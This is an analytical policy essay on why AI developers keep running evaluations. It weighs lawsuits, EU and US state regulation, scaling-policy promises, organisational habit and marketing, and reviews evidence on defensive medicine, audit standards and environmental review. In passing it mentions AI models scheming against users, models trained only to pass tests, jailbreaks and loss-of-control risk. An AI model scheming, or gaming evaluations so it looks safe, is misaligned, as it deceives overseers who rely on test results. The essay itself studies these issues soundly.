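The European fine is the only one that rises with the company's revenue. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office can also demand access to a model or ask a developer to withdraw it, although it prefers to start with technical discussions. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit that oversees these models as small and qualified outside evaluators as even scarcer.

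According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who sign and follow the Code will face less paperwork and legal uncertainty because European regulators will presume that they comply with the act. This is a kind of legal motive, but it concerns permission to sell a product and would remain even if nobody could sue over injuries.

The subjects of a developer's tests help show whether it is preparing for lawsuits or for regulators. Most private lawsuits so far concern self-harm and emotional dependence, so a developer preparing for them would be expected to accumulate tests of how its chatbot treats vulnerable people. The state laws define catastrophic risk as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime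 or cyberattack by a model without human oversight, or a model escaping control. A developer preparing for a regulator would therefore be expected to accumulate tests on weapons, hacking and loss of control, and most of the saturated tests in Anthropic's records cover these subjects. The two motives can overlap, because some of the states' October suits against OpenAI also cite the hacking of Hugging Face.

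Regulation can explain why a developer would continue a test after it stopped being useful. Many of these tests are older than the laws, though, so regulation cannot explain why developers started them. New York's legislature acknowledges in the act that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily.

Anthropic may repeat its influence test for a reason other than lawsuits. Large-scale manipulation mostly falls outside the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, but it is one of four risks that every signatory of the European Code must assess. The Code's system of tiers may also be why Anthropic has a "Tier 2" for manipulation. The European duty therefore explains the repeated testing at least as well as fear of American lawsuits does. It explains the choice of test less well, because the Code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations and a saturated test hardly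 qualifies.

These duties also complicate the comparison between public and internal models. Thorough testing of an internal model would still be evidence against the lawsuit explanation, but it would not show that the developer wanted the information for itself. All three states require regular summaries of the risks from internal use, so the developer may have tested the model to meet that requirement.

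### Promises a developer made earlier

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. He hoped that if a company publicly said more capable models required better safeguards, it would hurry to build those safeguards, because falling short would be embarrassing.

Karnofsky thinks this partly worked. Making models harder to jailbreak for help with biological and chemical weapons required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he thinks Anthropic's models became much harder to jailbreak in this way than they would have without the policy. He is still unsure whether this work deserved so much effort. The policy also led the company to concentrate on a few security measures that make models harder to steal, especially limits on how fast data can leave its network. He worries that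 this drew attention away from many smaller improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack.

The next level of the policy caused more trouble. Karnofsky thought that protecting models against government-backed hackers, on the timescale the policy implied, would require a pause of possibly several years or something equally drastic. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that none had. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he warns that staff who consider a requirement unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter and neglect its purpose. He adds that the people who have to do this work are often the ones who care most about safety.

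A rigid promise can make testing worse because staff may keep running a test only because the policy mentions it, or may interpret an important result according to what the company can tolerate. The second problem is harder to see from outside. A test that could trigger a long pause looks extremely relevant to decisions, but it is of little use if nobody feels free to report a bad result.

Karnofsky's account is valuable because he watched this happen, but he works for Anthropic and was defending a change he had led. Most of his examples also concern safeguards and security. Anthropic provided better evidence about testing in 2024, when it admitted that assessments every three months had crowded out more thorough ones.

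Critics of the change replied that the promise to pause was the whole point of the policy. They argued that a company was never bound by a promise if it could rewrite it as soon as it became hard to keep. Some said Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy was binding. The pressure Karnofsky felt is also what one would expect if the promise was starting to constrain the company.

He answered that a pause by one company was never a core aim, and that the original proposals allowed developers to continue if less careful rivals were racing ahead. He also doubts that anyone can say in advance when pausing alone would be wise. He thinks such a pause might look alarmist and encourage competitors, especially while the evidence of danger is ambiguous.

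Under the value-of-information formula, testing whether a model has crossed a threshold has no value for deciding what to do if crossing it no longer leads to any action, however honestly staff report the result. If crossing it leads to a pause the company can't accept, staff have a reason to avoid finding out. A moderate consequence, such as a stricter safeguard the company can build, avoids both problems. Karnofsky prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable.

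Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview in April partly supports him, since the company acted on what it found even though no rule required it to. But the critics are mainly worried about a future case in which a company would have far more to lose by acting, and one restricted release is little evidence about that.

Version 3.0 relies more on published documents, including the risk reports. Karnofsky concedes that the policy's text doesn't require companies to make them good. He expects outsiders to compare the reports and embarrass companies that publish poor ones. Such comparisons could also reward a company for a report that merely looks thorough.

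Writing things down can change what a company does. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards contained no surprising test result, but staff had to gather information from across the company to prepare it, and Karnofsky thought this put them in a much better position to see where the weaknesses were. Later, when someone proposed changing a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update, which discouraged careless decisions.

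A company that runs a test only because it promised to is likely to stop soon after the promise ends. Anthropic dropped its old structure of thresholds in February 2026, and by June it had stopped reporting several research tasks on which recent models all reached the maximum score. A company collecting evidence for court would have had some reason to keep those tasks, but the maximum scores would explain the decision equally well.

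The new laws will make this harder to observe because they turn a company's promises into legal duties. Under the state laws, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, which gives it another reason to promise little about its tests.

### Organisational habit

Organisations collected information they did not need long before AI evaluations existed. In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), Martha Feldman and James March tried to explain why organisations collect much more information than they use and still ask for more. They partly attributed this to incentives. The people who request information often don't pay for it. After a bad decision, critics can easily point to something the manager failed to find out, but hardly anyone blames a manager for an unnecessary report. Organisations also watch for surprises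 without a particular decision in mind.

The other part is symbolic. Outsiders, and even colleagues, often can't tell whether a decision was good, but they can see whether the people who made it gathered information first. So in a society that admires reasoned choice, gathering information becomes a sign of competence. A manager may ask for a study to show that he gathers information before deciding, and he may sincerely believe that he needs it.

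This theory fits cheap, automated tests of AI models quite well, because rerunning a question set takes little effort and an engineer who removes one may get the blame if the next model fails in that area. It fits expensive tests less well. Anthropic skipped uplift trials and expert red-teaming for Sonnet 5 and openly explained why, so at least one developer can give up such tests without feeling that it looks incompetent.

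Companies that run extra tests out of habit should have different internal records from those that run them for legal defence. If habit is the cause, unused tests should appear in confidential reports as often as in public ones, and staff should discuss them freely. A company preparing for lawsuits would expect opponents to read its files in discovery, so it would put its most reassuring tests where outsiders can see them and be careful about what its engineers write down.

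The accounting scholar Michael Power described a more anxious version of this behaviour in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004). If the public increasingly holds experts responsible for failures, such as an unsafe bridge or a bad loan, the experts start to manage a secondary risk to their own reputations as well as the risk of the failure itself. They then prefer procedures they can defend afterwards, keep fuller records and qualify their opinions. Power worried that experts would become less willing to give a frank judgement in difficult cases, where people need it most.

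In Power's account, companies face blame from journalists, politicians, customers and their own staff, as well as through lawsuits. If developers gained protection from lawsuits but kept running all the same tests, that would favor his explanation over the purely legal one.

In his earlier book, *The Audit Society* (1997), Power observed that auditors often check an organisation's system of controls instead of the work the system is meant to control, and that organisations then rearrange their work to leave records an auditor can check. Auditors in Illinois will likewise have to assess a developer's internal controls. This might catch a developer that ignored its own framework, but it could also encourage developers to prefer tests that produce tidy records over open-ended exploration.

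The sociologist Lauren Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance deals directly with the law. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws, which did not define discrimination precisely, regulated procedures more than outcomes, and were weakly enforced. Employers created visible structures, such as equal-opportunity offices and written policies, that managers could point to as signs of compliance while keeping much of their freedom over hiring and promotion. Edelman did not assume that the structures had no effect, since some of them did change how employers behaved.

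She and her colleagues later analysed 1,024 federal rulings on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 in *When Organizations Rule* (2011). Over that period, judges became more likely to treat the mere presence of the structures employers had built as evidence of fair treatment, especially where they could not observe an employer's conduct directly, so employers in effect helped to define what the law required of them.

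AI law has many of the features Edelman described. The state laws regulate procedures, let developers set the thresholds, and carry fines that are small for a large company. Developers also invented the safety framework before legislators required it. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match the three state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). OpenAI also endorsed the bill.

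The last step in Edelman's theory has yet to be tested, because courts have decided too few AI cases to show whether judges will accept a framework as proof of care. The frameworks have also been more than symbolic. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic's policy led the company to build safeguards it would not otherwise have built, which is the sort of change Edelman's critics would want to see. Her theory would gain support if developers with very different products and legal risks adopted nearly identical tests, and regulators approved them without asking what the results had changed.

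### Reputation and marketing

A worrying test result can be good advertising. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy*, a policy essay written when OpenAI's o1 was new, argues that evaluators and developers both gain from dramatic findings. A report that a model can scheme against its users attracts attention and makes the model seem clever. Developers can encourage such findings by choosing who gets access to a model and which results to feature in its system card.

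Leicht thinks this favours tests of what a model can do over tests of how often it does it. A finding that a model misbehaves 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as a finding that it does so 50% of the time, although the difference could matter enormously when deciding whether to release it. People who already worry about AI take such a result as proof of a dangerous ability, while sceptics point out that the testers had set the model up to misbehave.

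Leicht also warns that if companies keep releasing models after alarming test results and nothing terrible happens, opponents of regulation can cite those releases as a reason to ignore the next warning. He noted that no jurisdiction then required a model to achieve specific test results before release. That has partly changed, since European regulators can now restrict or withdraw a model, and developers have delayed or restricted some releases because of test results. His warning still applies to tests whose bad results nobody explains or acts on.

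The clearest sign of whether a company tests for marketing or for legal defence is how it publishes alarming results. Including such a result in a launch announcement may impress customers and investors, but it also helps an injured person argue that the company foresaw the danger. A company mainly worried about lawsuits would publish the result quietly, with many qualifications. If a developer displays it in a prominent chart, the motive is more likely to be publicity or a sincere wish to warn people.

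A company can also advertise good results that are weak evidence of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title word for presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. They examined whether models did well on popular safety tests simply because they were more capable.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a range of ability tests covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put every test on the same scale. They then found the single weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most, a method called principal component analysis. If *B* is the table of standardised scores and *v* contains the weights, the general ability of model *i* is

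$$\text{ability}_i = (Bv)_i$$

This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the ability scores. Finally, they compared the models' ranking by ability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation near 100% would mean the safety test ranked the models in almost the same order as the ability tests.

The correlation with ability was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which an AI model grades a chatbot's conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two answers. Tests of ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these two supposed measures of alignment were much like additional tests of ability. The amount of computing used to train a model predicted its rank on them about as well as ability did.

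Ren and colleagues did not show that developers chose these tests to mislead anyone. Both tests measure which answers people prefer, and people understandably prefer competent ones. A low correlation would not make a test good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one.

Checking whether safety scores correlate with general ability helps identify tests with little value for a decision. If a score follows general ability, a developer can predict that its next model will do better, so the result will rarely change a decision. A marketing department would like such a test because the score keeps improving, and a lawyer would like it because the model is likely to pass. The correlation therefore can't show whether the test was requested for marketing or for legal reasons.

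More recent records include safety tests on which scores don't simply rise with general ability. Mythos 5.1, despite its ability, did somewhat worse on single harmful requests than other recent Claude models. Scores on tests of dangerous abilities, however, are supposed to rise with general ability. A higher score on a hacking test may help sales, but it is a bad sign for safety, so a developer would struggle to present it as progress on safety. The main doubt about tests of a model's behaviour is now the one Cotra raised, that training may only teach a model to do well on the test.

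### Research and public evidence

A test may also look excessive because the person who needs its result works outside the company that ran it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's SB 53, describes how legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early, but may see harm come first if they wait for better evidence. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by making developers disclose evidence that can inform later laws. A result that doesn't change a release could still help a legislator decide whether the next law should limit a particular AI capability.

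Such evidence has to reach legislators in a usable form. California and New York require only summaries of results, and companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. The European report contains much more, but it goes to the AI Office, and other governments and rival companies may never see it. A summary is enough for a developer that wants only a record of care, but one that runs a test mainly to inform others should be willing to share its methods and disappointing results even when the law doesn't require it.

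Trend data can also help developers plan. The European Code requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. A series of comparable scores could support that estimate even if no single score affected a launch. Leicht suggests that evaluators state whether a result is meant to assess the current model or progress towards future ones. Critics could then no longer fault a trend measurement for failing to stop a release, and developers could not defend a useless release test by later calling it a trend measurement.

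Research needs more freedom because a researcher can't always say in advance who will use a finding. The Code allows for this by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour alongside the standard evaluations. Research should still look different from record-keeping. Researchers change a method when they stop learning from it, and they value surprising failures, whereas someone building a legal record would prefer to repeat the same test and get the same reassuring result.

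Some campaigners against rapid AI development think that even sincere public testing does harm. They argue that a company should have to prove its model is safe, but a system built on evaluations leaves outsiders to prove it is dangerous. They add that evaluators who depend on companies for access can't be fully independent, and that the money spent on evaluations would do more good if it went to campaigning for regulation. Defenders of evaluation answer that legislators can more easily require tests that already exist, and that evaluators helped get several current laws passed.

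Karnofsky now thinks that early proposals for scaling policies overestimated how well tests of ability would inform the world about risk. He gives the example of Anthropic's biological safeguards. More than nine months after the company introduced them, even a large trial had not produced compelling evidence that the risk was high. A government that had waited for those results would have learned something about how hard the question is, but would still have had to decide without an answer.

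## Measured effects of legal fear in medicine, auditing and environmental review

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how liability changes AI testing. The most direct way to learn whether lawsuits lead to extra tests would be to compare AI developers that people can easily sue with similar ones that they can't. The closest work is theoretical. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models the effect of making the supplier of an AI model liable for accidents, in addition to the businesses that build products on it. In its analysis, the extra liability makes safety spending more worthwhile, but it also cuts everyone's profits and so leaves less money for safety. The first effect is larger if safety spending can prevent most of the cost of accidents. Otherwise, making the supplier liable can reduce safety spending.

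Economists have measured the effects of legal pressure in other fields. The evidence is by far the best in medicine, because hospitals treat millions of patients under different liability rules. The evidence from auditing is more about a regulator's standard than about lawsuits, and the evidence from environmental review is mostly legal history.

### What doctors report

In May 2003, David Studdert of the Harvard School of Public Health and his colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that attract many malpractice claims, including neurosurgery, obstetrics and emergency medicine. Of the 824 doctors who replied (a 65% response rate), 93% said they practised defensive medicine, according to Newswise's *Defensive Medicine Widespread Among Physicians in Specialties at High Risk of Lawsuits*. The survey also asked for their most recent defensive act, and 43% of those who described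 one had used imaging that the patient did not clinically need.

Fear of lawsuits also led doctors to do less. In the previous three years, 42% had restricted their practice, for instance by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients who had complicated problems or seemed likely to sue. Researchers call this avoidance behaviour, and call the extra tests and referrals assurance behaviour. A developer that avoids a test because it expects bad news is acting more like the doctors who avoid patients than those who order extra tests.

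Shortly before the survey, several insurers had left Pennsylvania and the others had raised their premiums dramatically, according to *Practicing defensive medicine not uncommon*. Doctors who lacked confidence in their insurance reported more defensive practice. The 93% figure therefore describes high-risk specialists during an insurance crisis, though surveys elsewhere also produce high figures. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a study of emergency doctors in Türkiye, cites a meta-analysis that put the worldwide share at about three-quarters.

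### Limits on malpractice payouts

Many American states have tried to reduce defensive medicine by limiting what injured patients can win. The most common limit is a cap on non-economic damages, such as those for pain and suffering. States adopted caps at different times, so economists can compare how medical care changed in states with a new cap and in states without one.

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, used records of all elderly patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme, who were treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Legal reforms that directly reduced liability pressure, such as caps on damages, lowered medical spending on these patients by 5% to 9%. Deaths and complications did not change substantially.

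The effect was larger for patients with ischaemic heart disease than for those who had had a heart attack, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*. Ischaemic disease is the milder condition, so doctors have more room to add treatment of doubtful value. The extra treatment had some benefit, but it cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year. A defensive test can likewise have some value and still be a very poor use of money.

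The main objection to this study is that Medicare was changing how it paid hospitals in the mid-1980s, which could have lowered spending in the same states over the same years. When the Congressional Budget Office ran a similar analysis, it first found that hospital spending fell by 5.2% after caps took effect. Once it controlled for earlier hospital prices, the estimate shrank to roughly 2% and was no longer statistically significant.

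Paik, Black and Hyman (2017), in *Damage caps and defensive medicine, revisited*, studied nine states that adopted caps on malpractice damages between 2002 and 2005, when Medicare's pricing rules were well established. The caps had no significant effect on hospital spending, and spending on doctors' services rose by about 4%. In a Cato Institute brief, *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*, the same researchers re-examined the caps of the 1980s. They could reproduce a fall in spending like the one Kessler and McClellan had found, but it shrank to almost nothing when they controlled for more differences between states.

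*Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* (Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black, 2017) examined testing rates in the same nine states, using records of about two million Medicare patients a year. After the caps took effect, rates of cardiac stress tests rose, and in most versions of the analysis so did rates of CT and MRI scans, typically by 4% to 6%. The caps should have reduced scans if doctors had been ordering them out of fear of lawsuits. Invasive heart procedures did not rise and may have fallen.

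A companion study by the same team offers an explanation. Doctors can look for heart disease with a stress test or with catheterisation, which is more precise but involves threading a tube into the heart. After damage caps took effect, doctors used catheterisation less often as the first test and stress tests more often, so the number of patients they checked stayed about the same. They also became much less likely to follow a stress test with catheterisation. They seem to have been more willing to accept an uncertain result when they had less to fear from a lawsuit.

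Legal fear may have little effect on whether someone runs a first test but a large effect on what they do if the result is ambiguous. For example, an AI developer worried about lawsuits might order another evaluation after an unclear score, even if it already knows enough to decide. This difference matters for anyone who hopes to detect legal motives by counting tests.

In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (January 2026), Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 findings on malpractice reforms. They concluded that caps on non-economic damages reduced overall use of medical services without making patients worse off, but that the evidence on diagnostic tests and childbirth was mixed. Among the better-designed studies, one found that caps reduced X-ray orders from office visits, and several single-state studies found no effect on testing. The Kentucky Hospital Association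 funded the review, and hospitals have an interest in limiting malpractice suits.

Courtemanche and Garuccio point out that studies finding no effect are hard to interpret, because either the law made no difference or the estimate was too imprecise to detect one. *Does patient behaviour drive physicians to practice defensive medicine?* raises another objection to this whole line of research, which is that states may adopt caps because claims are rising or care is getting worse. In that case, medical practice might have changed even without the cap.

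### Hospitals where some patients cannot sue

Federal law prevents active-duty American service members from suing over care from military doctors in military hospitals. Their families and military retirees can sue over care in the same hospitals, and everyone, including active-duty members, can sue over care at civilian hospitals under contract with the military. Frakes and Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* uses these differences to study what happens when there is no threat of a lawsuit.

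Simply comparing patients who can and cannot sue would be misleading, because soldiers are younger and healthier than retired people. Comparing military with civilian hospitals would also be misleading, because the two may practise medicine differently. Frakes and Gruber therefore combined the comparisons. If *Y* is the amount of care a patient receives, the effect of immunity is

$$(Y_{\text{active, on base}} - Y_{\text{active, off base}}) - (Y_{\text{other, on base}} - Y_{\text{other, off base}})$$

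The first bracket contains the effect of immunity plus any general difference between the two kinds of hospital. The second contains only the general difference, so subtracting it leaves the effect of immunity. In one analysis of conditions that needed prompt treatment, care was about 6.6% less intensive on base than off base for active-duty patients and about 3.2% less intensive for other patients. The difference of about 3.4 percentage points is the estimated effect of immunity.

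This method could still be biased if active-duty patients chose their hospital for different reasons than other patients did. Frakes and Gruber checked for this using 15 military hospitals that closed or became clinics during the study, which forced some service members into civilian care. After a closure, active-duty patients in the area received 3% to 4% more intensive treatment relative to other patients.

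Frakes and Gruber used records covering nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by about 5% overall. Patients who could not sue also received 22% less diagnostic testing. Most of the tests they counted were common and non-invasive, such as X-rays and scans.

The 5% figure is imprecise. Estimates in the study's appendix range from under 2% to about 13%, depending on the patient group and method. Military doctors are also more likely than civilian ones to earn a salary, so they have less financial reason to order tests. It is also unclear whether doctors practise more or less defensively with healthy patients.

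This is still the best evidence that legal fear produces extra testing, because it comes from a complete change in liability, whereas a cap only reduces the size of some awards. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, one of the study's researchers concluded that defensive medicine exists but has a limited effect on total American health spending.

### Why surveys produce larger numbers

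Studdert's 93% and the military study's 5% are compatible because the survey counted doctors and the military study measured spending. In the survey, a doctor who orders one unnecessary scan a year counts as practising defensive medicine, as does a doctor who orders one every day.

In a study by Michael Rothberg and colleagues, the measured cost of defensive medicine depended heavily on whether partly defensive orders were counted. According to AcademyHealth, a health research organisation, 36 hospital doctors rated more than 4,200 of their own orders, for 769 patients, from 0 (not at all defensive) to 4 (completely defensive). They rated 28% of orders as at least partly defensive. Those orders made up 13% of costs, while completely defensive orders made up 2.9%. The abstract appears in *How much is wasted on defensive medicine?*, published by PNHP, a group that campaigns for a single public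 health insurer.

Doctors would probably still place most of the partly defensive orders if the law changed, because they have other reasons for them. A doctor may order a scan because the patient is worried, colleagues would order one, it might show something, and the doctor fears a lawsuit. Asked in a survey whether fear of lawsuits played a part, that doctor would truthfully say yes, but might well order the scan even if the patient could not sue. AcademyHealth adds that blaming lawyers can be a convenient excuse for overusing tests.

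Doctors may also misjudge their own behaviour. In Rothberg's study, the doctors who wrote the most defensive orders spent less than those who wrote fewer. If doctors can't reliably say how much their worries affect their spending, a survey of AI safety staff might have the same weakness, even if everyone answered sincerely.

Don McCanne, a doctor commenting on the study for PNHP, doubts that even 2.9% of costs were completely defensive. He argues that nobody could successfully blame a doctor for leaving out a test that could not possibly help the patient. The same causation argument makes pointless AI tests seem legally worthless. But it assumes that people understand and trust the law, and doctors often don't. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in *JAMA*, says that doctors tend to know the law incompletely and to respond little to real differences in their risk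 of liability.

Studies of caps could also understate the effect of legal fear, because a doctor who doesn't know that the state has adopted a cap has no reason to change anything. A doctor who does know may still dread the lawsuit itself. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that 31% of doctors have faced a malpractice suit at some point and that more than 70% of suits end without a payment. But a suit without a payment still takes time, causes stress and can damage a reputation, and caps do little to prevent these harms. Military immunity removes the lawsuit as well as the payout, which may be why it had a clearer effect on testing.

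Barring some patients from suing probably doesn't remove every effect of lawsuits on their care. Military doctors learn much of their medicine from a profession that lawsuits have shaped for decades, and they also treat patients who can sue. Some of their habits are likely to carry over to patients who can't, in which case the 22% figure is too low.

### Whether the extra care helps anyone

If doctors cut useful tests along with useless ones, patients should do worse when liability falls. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of this question. Outside obstetrics, 15 of the 20 studies of deaths found no link with liability risk, and the other five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link. The military study also found no evidence of worse outcomes, although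 Frakes and Gruber did not consider this conclusive.

The *JAMA* editorial objected that the review had combined subtle changes in the law with other measures of legal pressure, such as insurance premiums, and that this may have hidden a real effect. The behavior of doctors who never notice a legal change provides little evidence about whether liability improves care.

Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found that medical practice may respond more to changes in the clinical standard the law holds doctors to than to caps on damages. In later work, they found that a change in the standard improved several measures of care in areas where care had been poor and had no detectable effect where it was already good. A liability rule can therefore improve the worst practice even if the average study finds no effect.

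Defensive medicine may protect doctors from malpractice claims. Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine ‘Work’?* reports on a study of more than 18 million hospital admissions in Florida between 2000 and 2009. In six of seven specialties, doctors who spent more faced fewer malpractice claims, after adjusting for differences between their patients. Among internal medicine doctors, the lowest-spending fifth (about $19,000 per admission) had a 1.5% chance of an alleged malpractice incident the following year, compared with 0.3% for the highest-spending fifth (about $39,000).

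The study can't show why. Extra tests may have prevented mistakes, or they may have persuaded patients and lawyers that the doctor had tried everything. The high spenders may also have differed in other ways, such as having more time to talk to patients. Whatever the cause, a doctor who sees the pattern has a good reason to keep ordering tests. A company lawyer who noticed that developers with thorough documentation attracted fewer suits might have a similar reason to keep ordering evaluations.

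### Audits of financial controls

After frauds at Enron and other large companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires the outside auditors of many public companies to report on internal controls, the checks that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to regulate auditors. The board's Auditing Standard No. 2 set out how to examine internal controls.

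Companies and accountants soon complained that the standard caused costly and unnecessary testing. An auditor could spend days on controls over expenses too small for any mistake in them to seriously distort the accounts. In 2007, the board replaced the standard with Auditing Standard No. 5, which required auditors to start with the risk of a serious error in the accounts and concentrate on the controls relevant to that risk. The board also dropped procedures it considered unnecessary.

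Krishnan, Krishnan and Song (2011), in *The Effect of Auditing Standard No. 5 on Audit Fees*, write that policymakers expected the standard to make audits more efficient and lower costs, especially for smaller and simpler companies, which had borne a disproportionate share of the burden. To measure its effect on fees, the researchers studied only companies that kept the same auditor, because a new auditor's unfamiliarity with a company could have distorted the comparison.

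*The Impact of PCAOB Auditing Standard No. 5 on Audit Fees* (2012) examined a large sample of the first companies required to switch to the standard, for financial years ending on or after November 15, 2007. Audit fees fell after the switch, and the study found no evidence that audit quality fell. It concluded that the new standard had made audits of internal controls more efficient.

But fees had already begun to fall before 2007, as companies repaired their controls and auditors gained experience. Large companies also changed standards at about the same time, so it is hard to find a comparison group like the families and retired members in the military study. The new standard probably saved money, but how much is uncertain.

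Auditors may have dropped some tests that would have caught real problems, along with many that would not. After 2007, companies that had to correct their published accounts became more likely to have declared their controls effective, although such corrections often mean that the controls had failed. The regulator's 2010 inspections also found significant deficiencies in audits of internal controls.

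This is weaker evidence about lawsuits than the medical studies, because the pressure came largely from a regulator's standard. But it is useful evidence about what happens when a regulator tells people to test less and choose their tests better. Average cost and quality can look fine while the revised tests miss more of the rare failures they are meant to find. A similar reform of AI testing would need to monitor missed dangers as well as costs.

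### Environmental impact statements

The National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement for certain projects that the government builds, funds or approves. The statement must address a project's significant environmental effects and identify feasible alternatives that could reduce them, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh explains in an opinion reprinted in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*.

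Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency can approve a damaging project, even when a less harmful option exists, as long as it has properly studied the damage. The Supreme Court calls the act a "purely procedural statute", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision Limits NEPA Review Scope*. Opponents who sue under the act therefore can't argue simply that the project is a bad idea, so they argue that the study left something out. An agency can protect itself by studying more subjects and writing more pages, even if it has already made up its mind.

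The best-known recent example concerns a proposed 88-mile crude-oil railway in Utah. The federal Surface Transportation Board prepared an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages before approving it, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Restores Agency Deference In NEPA Reviews* (2025). Opponents sued, and an appeals court still threw out the approval, holding that the board should have looked harder at the effects of more oil drilling at one end of the route and more refining at the other.

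The length of a single environmental impact statement doesn't show how much of it was written out of fear of lawsuits. A railway through mountains raises many real environmental questions, and the consultants who write these statements may have their own reasons to make them long. Every major federal project falls under the same act, so researchers have no obvious comparison group of similar projects that opponents can't challenge under it. Fear of lawsuits is a plausible explanation for the length, but nobody has tested it as well as Frakes and Gruber tested defensive medicine.

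In June 2023, Congress limited environmental impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, and normally gave agencies two years to finish them. The page limits exclude citations and appendices, so an agency can comply by moving material into an appendix. Regulations had said since 1978 that a statement should normally take fewer than 150 pages, which suggests that page limits alone do little if agencies still expect courts to punish omissions.

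The Supreme Court addressed that expectation on May 29, 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the railway case, ruling 8–0 for the project's supporters. According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, courts must defer to agencies when reviewing these statements, and the act focuses on the proposed project itself. The Court also said that a judge does not always have to cancel a project's approval while the agency fixes a flawed statement. An omission is therefore less likely to lead to a cancelled approval, so an agency has less reason to include everything.

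The ruling also confirmed that an agency need not study effects it has no authority to prevent. This is very close to the idea of decision relevance, because a chapter on oil drilling can't change what the railway board does about drilling if the board has no power to stop it. The chapter might still be useful to someone else, such as a state regulator who can refuse a drilling permit, but the board now has little reason under the act to write it.

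Lawyers disagreed about how much the ruling would change. The law firm Fredrikson noted that Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought it followed from the Court's earlier decisions. The firm expected lower courts to disagree too about how much the ruling had changed. In an interview reprinted by Bracewell (2025), the lawyer Ann Navaro emphasised that courts must defer to an agency's factual judgements about where its analysis should end.

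Nobody appears to have measured yet whether agencies now write shorter or more useful statements. A statement begun just after the ruling would not be due until mid-2027 under the two-year deadline. Even then, researchers would have to separate the ruling's effects from those of the page limits and check that agencies had not just moved pages into appendices.

### What carries over to AI

The medical evidence makes it plausible that some AI tests are run mainly because of lawsuits, but it can't show how many. If a developer responded to liability exactly as the military doctors did, removing liability would cut its testing by about a fifth, but there are good reasons to expect a different figure.

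AI companies employ lawyers to keep track of liability rules, which doctors often misunderstand. A developer should therefore notice a change in liability quickly, and may respond to it more strongly than doctors do. But a developer pays for its own tests, whereas many civilian doctors earn money from theirs. This makes salaried military doctors a better comparison than most, although they don't pay for scans themselves.

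Doctors in Studdert's study practised more defensively when they doubted their insurance cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI losses seen so far, but that insurers are adding more exclusions as losses grow. If AI developers lose confidence in their cover, they too may become more defensive, even if the law stays the same.

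Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they sell them throughout the United States. A change in one state's liability law therefore affects all of these companies at once, which leaves researchers without a comparison group. A large developer's extra test may also raise what courts expect of the whole industry, whereas one doctor's extra scan has little effect on what courts expect of other doctors.

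The standard of care is also much less settled in AI than in medicine. In Craswell and Calfee's model, uncertainty about the standard can lead to too much care or too little, so evidence of excessive care in medicine does not imply the same in AI. Frakes and Jena's results suggest that what courts come to expect of developers may matter more than how much they have to pay.

It would be even harder to show that developers could safely drop some of their tests. In the military study, about 0.47% of patients died within 90 days of admission. That is more than 11,000 deaths across roughly 2.45 million admissions, enough that researchers might notice if less testing was killing people. A catastrophe caused by AI would be so rare that years without one would be little evidence of whether the missing tests mattered. Researchers could more easily study everyday harms, such as bad medical advice from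 chatbots, because these happen often enough to measure.

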